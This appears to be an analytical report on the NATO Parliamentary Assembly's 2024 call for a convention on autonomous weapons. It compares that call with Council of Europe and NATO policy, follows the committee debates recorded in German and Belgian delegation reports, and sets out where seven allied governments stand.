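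The accompanying report by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe treats some autonomous weapons as already prohibited by international law. For other, "partially autonomous" weapons, it proposes a legal framework to ensure that their use complies with the laws of war. The report recommends eventually putting these rules in an international convention. Until then, it recommends that states at least develop a non-binding code of conduct, which could also guide the treaty's negotiators.

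| | Resolution 495 (2024) | Resolution 2485 and its report (2023) | NATO policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A convention, but no request to negotiate one | An eventual convention, with a code of conduct in the meantime | Policy that allies have agreed among themselves |
| Prohibitions | None specified | Some systems, as already illegal | No category of weapon, but all use must be lawful |
| Rules for other weapons | Unspecified | A framework for complying with the laws of war | Six principles for AI, including reliability and governability |
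| Legal basis | Humanitarian law only through NATO's principles | The laws of war and European human rights law | International law, including humanitarian and human rights law |

The claim that existing law already prohibits some of these weapons can be challenged. No treaty bans a weapon for being autonomous, and a ship's automatic gun may be lawful. The claim is more convincing for a weapon that nobody can supervise and whose effects nobody can predict, because its users could not take the precautions the law requires. States would still disagree about which weapons fit that description, and a treaty could settle the question.

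The Council of Europe proposal includes a code of conduct, a practical idea that Resolution 495 lacks. Treaty negotiations can take a decade, and a code would give armed forces common rules in the meantime. But governments that dislike treaties might treat the code as a substitute for the convention. The proposal at least guards against this by making the code a step towards a binding text.

In a later text on AI in armed conflict, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe also cites its own Resolution 2485 in support of strict regulation. The text warns that such systems might fail to distinguish an armed soldier from a civilian holding a harmless object, and that too little human oversight could leave gaps in accountability.

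In March 2024, eight months before the Montréal session, the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a global organisation of national parliaments, adopted the resolution *Addressing the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapon systems* (2024) by consensus in Geneva. It starts from the weapons' effects on people and states that regulating autonomy in weapons "requires a holistic understanding of its effects", whereas Resolution 495 starts from leadership in AI and NATO's technological edge. The consensus included parliaments from far outside the Western alliance, although it does not show how each of them would have voted.

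NATO's policy on autonomous systems is in line with the CCW's 2019 guiding principles. Governments can apply it now through testing, training and procurement. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO recognises that allies need access to specialised laboratories and testing facilities, and that it should develop a baseline of best practice for testing and certifying AI. Such work may do more for human control in the next few years than a future treaty.

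But the policy places no obligation on Russia, China or anyone else outside NATO. The strategy also indicates that responsible adoption should reflect the UN General Assembly's "landmark resolution on AI". This is probably the resolution of March 2024, which covers only non-military AI. The Assembly therefore went beyond NATO policy by declaring a convention necessary. Resolution 495 is less specific than NATO policy about how armed forces should behave, and less specific than the Council of Europe text about what a treaty should contain.

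### After Montréal

The Assembly had two good opportunities in 2025 to repeat the call. The first was Declaration 496, which it adopted in Dayton, Ohio, in May as its message to the NATO summit in The Hague. The declaration, included in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Policy Recommendations Adopted in 2025* (2025), makes 32 requests to heads of state and government. One is for a plan to speed up the adoption of innovative technologies, but none concerns autonomous weapons or a convention.

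The second was Resolution 503 on uncrewed warfare, which the Science and Technology Committee presented in Ljubljana that October. It is clearly based on Resolution 495. The opening paragraph again links leadership in a technology to NATO's technological edge, the first request is nearly the same but with "uncrewed systems" instead of "AI", and the request for a "proactive and coherent strategic framework" is identical. Resolution 503 omits the call for a convention. In its place, the third paragraph stresses that uncrewed systems complement crewed ones rather than replace them.

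Resolution 503 neither withdraws nor repeats the earlier call for a convention. The Assembly could have repeated it when welcoming investment in autonomy, where it strongly supported the decision of DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups, to focus on autonomy and unmanned systems in 2026. The omission suggests that the call was not a priority for the committee a year after Montréal, although a treaty on autonomous weapons may have seemed a separate subject because people still pilot many drones remotely.

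The committee's programme for 2026 included no report on autonomous weapons, so a new resolution on them had no obvious basis. It is unconfirmed whether any text adopted at the Berlin session in November 2026 repeats, strengthens or abandons the call for a convention.

NATO's reaction to paragraph 3 is also unclear. The Secretary General's written comments on the Assembly's recommendations usually take a few months. NATO (2020) issued the comments on the 2019 texts in February 2020, so comments on Resolution 495 would have been due in early 2025. It has not been established whether they addressed the convention or whether any allied government responded directly.

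An endorsement would have been surprising in any case. The Secretary General comments as chairman of the North Atlantic Council, where allies decide by consensus, and could hardly support a treaty on which they disagree. When a member of the European Parliament pressed Ruge in Montréal about Ukraine's application to join NATO, he likewise replied that he did not count individual votes, because reaching consensus is what matters in NATO.

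## What legislators said and where their countries stand

In the Assembly's known debates, members have shown little open disagreement about lethal autonomous weapon systems, although their governments disagree about them at the UN. National delegations report on each session to their own parliaments, and these reports give a partial picture of the debates. The German reports are the most useful because they name speakers and summarise what each said.

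### Montréal, November 2024

The Science and Technology Committee discussed Sven Clement's report on AI on Sunday 24 November, just before it considered the draft of Resolution 495. According to the German Bundestag's account, Stuart Anderson of the United Kingdom asked how legislation and governments could keep up with AI, and Clement replied that the responsible authorities should follow the work continuously. Aleš Rezar of Slovenia asked about disinformation campaigns that use AI, and Clement recommended stronger institutions and better media literacy.

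As far as the account shows, neither Anderson nor Clement connected Anderson's question to weapons, though it could easily have led to topics such as legal reviews of software updates that change how a drone chooses its targets. The account doesn't name anyone who took part in the discussion of the resolution itself.

The next day the plenary debated five draft resolutions from its committees and adopted them all. The German account does not name the speakers or give the vote count, so there is evidence of unanimity only in the committee.

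### What the delegation reports can show

The German reports record abstentions, so their use of "unanimously" deserves some trust. They note two abstentions when the economics committee adopted a report in Montréal, and one when the Science and Technology Committee passed a resolution in Copenhagen a year earlier. But a unanimous vote includes only the members present, and the reports do not give the attendance at each committee.

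Silence in the record is much weaker evidence, because the German account covers the whole committee debate on Resolution 495 in three sentences. A member could have spoken against a convention for five minutes without the account mentioning it.

It is unclear whether the American delegation attended the Ljubljana session of October 2025. The Bundestag's report says the US government shutdown prevented the delegation from travelling, but it also describes Mike Turner of the United States arguing for additions on industrial cooperation to the resolution on uncrewed warfare. Turner may have sent the amendment in writing, or the report may have presented a list of amendments as a debate. *Assemblée parlementaire de l'OTAN* (Safai, 2025), the Belgian delegation's report, counts more than 245 parliamentarians from all 32 NATO countries and their partners, which is hard to reconcile with an absent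 American delegation. If the Americans did stay at home, the committee's unanimous vote on Resolution 503 did not include the Assembly's largest delegation.

Authors choose material that will interest readers at home. Safai's account of the committees opens with a Belgian senator's report on Chinese disinformation. The introduction presents the Assembly's message on drones as a call to invest more in them and does not mention the legal concerns in Resolution 503.

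The German delegation's reports on the Luxembourg, Montréal, Dayton and Ljubljana sessions came out three to six months after each session, so its report on the Berlin session of 20 to 23 November 2026 is likely to appear between late February and late May 2027. The Belgian delegation can be faster. Safai's earlier report of the same title, on the Dayton session of May 2025, came out about a month after the session. It is not yet established what members said about autonomous weapons in Berlin or at the spring session before it. The best check on all these accounts would be the Assembly's summaries of committee discussions, which it publishes in its online library.

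### The fuller debates of 2023

The committee had discussed autonomous systems at greater length the year before Montréal. Joe Weingarten, a German Social Democrat, presented his draft report on robotics and autonomous systems in Luxembourg in May 2023. The Bundestag's *Frühjahrstagung der Parlamentarischen Versammlung der NATO* (2023) lists the legal regulation of new technology, "especially" autonomous systems, among the main subjects of that meeting.

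Weingarten told the committee that most systems were still only partly autonomous, but that advances in AI would soon change this. Weingarten added that many questions of ethical and legal responsibility remained open and that NATO should press for international regulation. According to the Bundestag's summary, the discussion made clear that legal rules for the use of autonomous systems were urgently needed. This is the strongest support for regulation in the German accounts of these sessions, but the summary names no speaker. It is also unclear whether members meant a treaty, common NATO rules or national laws.

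Kevan Jones of the United Kingdom, the only member the summary names, argued separately that more autonomous systems would make interoperability more important and that EU and NATO systems had to be able to work together. Weingarten answered both members' points by saying that the report simply described reality and raised more questions than it answered.

The committee returned to the subject in Copenhagen that October and first heard from Iben Yde, head of the centre for international and operational law at the Royal Danish Defence College. According to the Bundestag's account, Yde thought bans on AI research had little chance of success, because governments could hardly restrain the civilian sector and some states would ignore a ban anyway. Yde preferred to leave research as free as possible and regulate the use of AI throughout a system's life. When Jones asked whether NATO needed standards,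 Yde said it did and that work on them was under way. James Sunderland, also of the United Kingdom, asked how anyone could regulate such a complex subject. Yde advised politicians to start from ethical principles, since autonomous systems could also bring people unexpected benefits.

Yde's doubts about research bans have little bearing on a ban on particular weapons. Companies will keep improving image recognition regardless of any treaty, but an army can still refuse to field a munition that selects people as targets. The worry that some states will ignore the rules is more serious, and it also applies to a weapons treaty. A treaty could, however, require regulation throughout a system's life.

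In Copenhagen, Weingarten again called for international regulation, this time to keep these technologies away from states that reject the rules-based international order. That is an argument for export controls, which would leave NATO's own forces free to use the weapons. Such controls would also come a little late, since Weingarten told the same meeting that China already dominated the world market for combat drones. The two speeches show that members might support "international regulation" for different reasons, such as making commanders answerable for what their weapons do or stopping Russia from buying them.

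Turhan Çömez of Türkiye suggested that the report also cover training and how long autonomous systems last. The committee then unanimously adopted the report with changes.

Rune Pilgaard Nielsen, an outside speaker and Danish military analyst, came closest to objecting to regulation. He accepted that politicians would regulate but warned that they also had to trust the armed forces, which would otherwise achieve less than they could. In the discussion afterwards, participants pointed out that democracies already keep their armed forces under strong controls.

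### Drones without much debate about control, 2025

In Dayton in 2025, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the committee that people still steered many drones in Ukraine by hand, but predicted that drones would soon be much more automated. The Bundestag's *Frühjahrstagung der Parlamentarischen Versammlung der NATO* (2025) records that Clement then asked how weapons could depend less on software, and that Çelenk Özen of Türkiye asked how AI could support peace processes. It records no question about who would control the automated drones. Clement later presented a draft report on uncrewed warfare and argued that it should take account of a legal and ethical framework, in line with the committee's work on AI. The account contains no discussion of the draft.

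In Dayton, Thordis Kolbrun Gylfadottir of Iceland asked how far open debate could endanger trust between allies. The question was not about autonomous weapons. But if other members share the concern, they may prefer to settle differences over a text before the committee meets, and a delegation report would not show that.

In Ljubljana, James Henry Bergeron, political adviser to the commander of NATO's Allied Maritime Command, told the committee that uncrewed and autonomous systems raised new questions of command, control and responsibility. Members raised other subjects. Anderson asked how parliaments could promote innovation, Bart Kroon of the Netherlands called for more flexible procurement, and others brought up ports, the Arctic and civilian industry. Çömez asked for more precise security objectives in the draft of Resolution 503, according to the Bundestag's report.

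Members do ask about treaties that interest them. At the same meeting, Cheryl Gallant of Canada mentioned reports that Russia might be developing nuclear-armed satellites and asked whether anyone could enforce the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The head of Slovenia's space office conceded that the means of enforcement were limited. The members' silence on a treaty for autonomous weapons is therefore slightly stronger evidence of indifference, though not proof.

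### Where seven governments stand

In Geneva and New York, allied governments have been more open about their differences. The table shows where seven of them stand, based on their statements and papers for the UN talks and their votes in late 2025 on the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons.

| Government | A new treaty? | What it would prohibit | Human control | 2025 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
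| United States | Opposed | Only what existing law already forbids | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Against |
| United Kingdom | Opposed | Only what existing law already forbids | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | For |
| France | Wants international rules, agreed in the CCW | Lethal weapons wholly outside human control and a responsible chain of command | Enough for commanders to remain responsible | For |
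| Germany | Similar to France | The same weapons as France | Similar to France | For |
| Belgium | In favour | Weapons that people cannot meaningfully control | Meaningful human control | For |
| Poland | Has not pressed for one | Joined a proposal based on existing law | Has described it as control by the state | Abstained |
| Türkiye | Sees a general ban as premature without an agreed definition | Nothing beyond existing law | Accepts the idea, but as no new legal standard | Abstained |

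Countries disagree mainly over whether existing law is enough. In 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Poland joined Australia, Japan and South Korea in proposing draft articles for the Geneva talks. The articles would prohibit weapons that already cannot be used lawfully, such as those designed to attack civilians. In 2022 France, Germany and five other European countries had proposed that states outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions.

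The French and German ban is narrow because it covers only weapons under no human command, which few armies would want. The loitering munition that a commander sends to search a road for military trucks for an hour would probably fall under the rules for other weapons instead, because the commander has set the target, area and time. The American approach would also allow it if the commander had used appropriate judgment. Under a Belgian-style ban, whether it was allowed would depend on how well the commander understood what it might hit and whether anyone could stop it. On this weapon, France may be closer to the United States than to Belgium, even though France wants new rules and the United States does not.

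States could vote for the UN resolution while opposing a treaty, as the United Kingdom did. The resolution encouraged states to finish the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, which left its legal form open.

The United States supported the UN resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but opposed the one of late 2025. When the Assembly met in Montréal in November 2024, some allies were abstaining in New York but none was voting against. Calling for a convention was therefore less awkward for American members than it would have been a year later. The resolution of October 2026 received 163 votes in support, but the total does not show which allies voted for it.

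### Parliaments that departed from their governments

Belgium is the clearest case. In July 2018 its Chamber of Representatives passed a resolution asking the government to work for an international ban on killer robots and fully automated armed drones, and to ensure that Belgian forces never used them. The government was more cautious at the time. By November 2026 Belgium was the only NATO member among the seven countries proposing that states negotiate a protocol. The resolution may have contributed to this change, but it was followed by eight years of campaigning and of war in Ukraine, and several other governments changed their minds without any such resolution.

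Vincent Blondel, a Belgian senator, has chaired the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee since Montréal. In the German accounts, Blondel asks about undersea cables, research security and nuclear weapons in space, but never about a treaty on autonomous weapons. Blondel was the member best placed to bring the Belgian position into the committee but does not seem to have done so in 2025, though chairs often keep their own views out of a debate.

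In *Proceed with Caution*, a December 2023 report on AI in weapon systems, a House of Lords select committee urged the British government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and to ensure human control throughout a weapon's life. The government declined to adopt a definition. The report did not commit the House of Lords as a whole, but it shows that British legislators could examine the subject in far more detail at home than they did at the Assembly.

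### How the vote could still be unanimous

Resolution 495 passed unanimously partly because its wording was vague. A French member and a Belgian member could both support its call for a convention while having different treaties in mind.

That does not explain the votes of members whose governments opposed any new treaty. The British members Anderson and Gordon McKee spoke at the committee's meeting in Montréal, as did the American Rich McCormick, who asked about small nuclear reactors for AI data centres. Some or all of them may have left before the vote, but it would be surprising if every British and American member had.

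These members were not speaking for their governments. Several belonged to opposition parties, whose members can vote for a treaty that the government rejects. Clement belongs to Luxembourg's Pirate Party and Anderson is a Conservative, and neither party was in government in November 2024. Johann Wadephul, who led the German delegation in Montréal, was also in opposition then and became foreign minister the following May.

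But the same freedom allowed members to oppose the convention for their own reasons, and apparently none did. They probably had little to gain from holding up a non-binding text that was otherwise easy to support. Some may not have given paragraph 3 much thought, since the committee also questioned Canada's innovation minister, dealt with three reports and elected its officers that day. These explanations are inferences from the agenda and the wording, because the German account does not include any member's explanation of the vote.

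Members may also have been sincere in wanting binding rules. The best evidence is the 2023 discussion in Luxembourg, and Weingarten's appeal for international regulation came close to a call for a treaty. But Weingarten was not in the German delegation in Montréal, and the German accounts of the committee's debates from 2023 to 2025 name no other member who pressed for international rules on autonomous weapons in particular. The text of the three amendments and the names of their proposers would show whether anyone fought for paragraph 3 or tried to weaken it.

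In Dayton, Blondel asked what influence the Assembly's reports and resolutions have on NATO. According to the Bundestag's account, Mircea Geoană, a former NATO deputy secretary general, replied that the alliance's decision-makers read them attentively because they reflect political currents in the member countries. The debates are much better evidence that legislators want some kind of legal rules than that they have agreed on a treaty, but a decision-maker who read Resolution 495 as a reflection of those currents would conclude that parliaments across the alliance want a convention.
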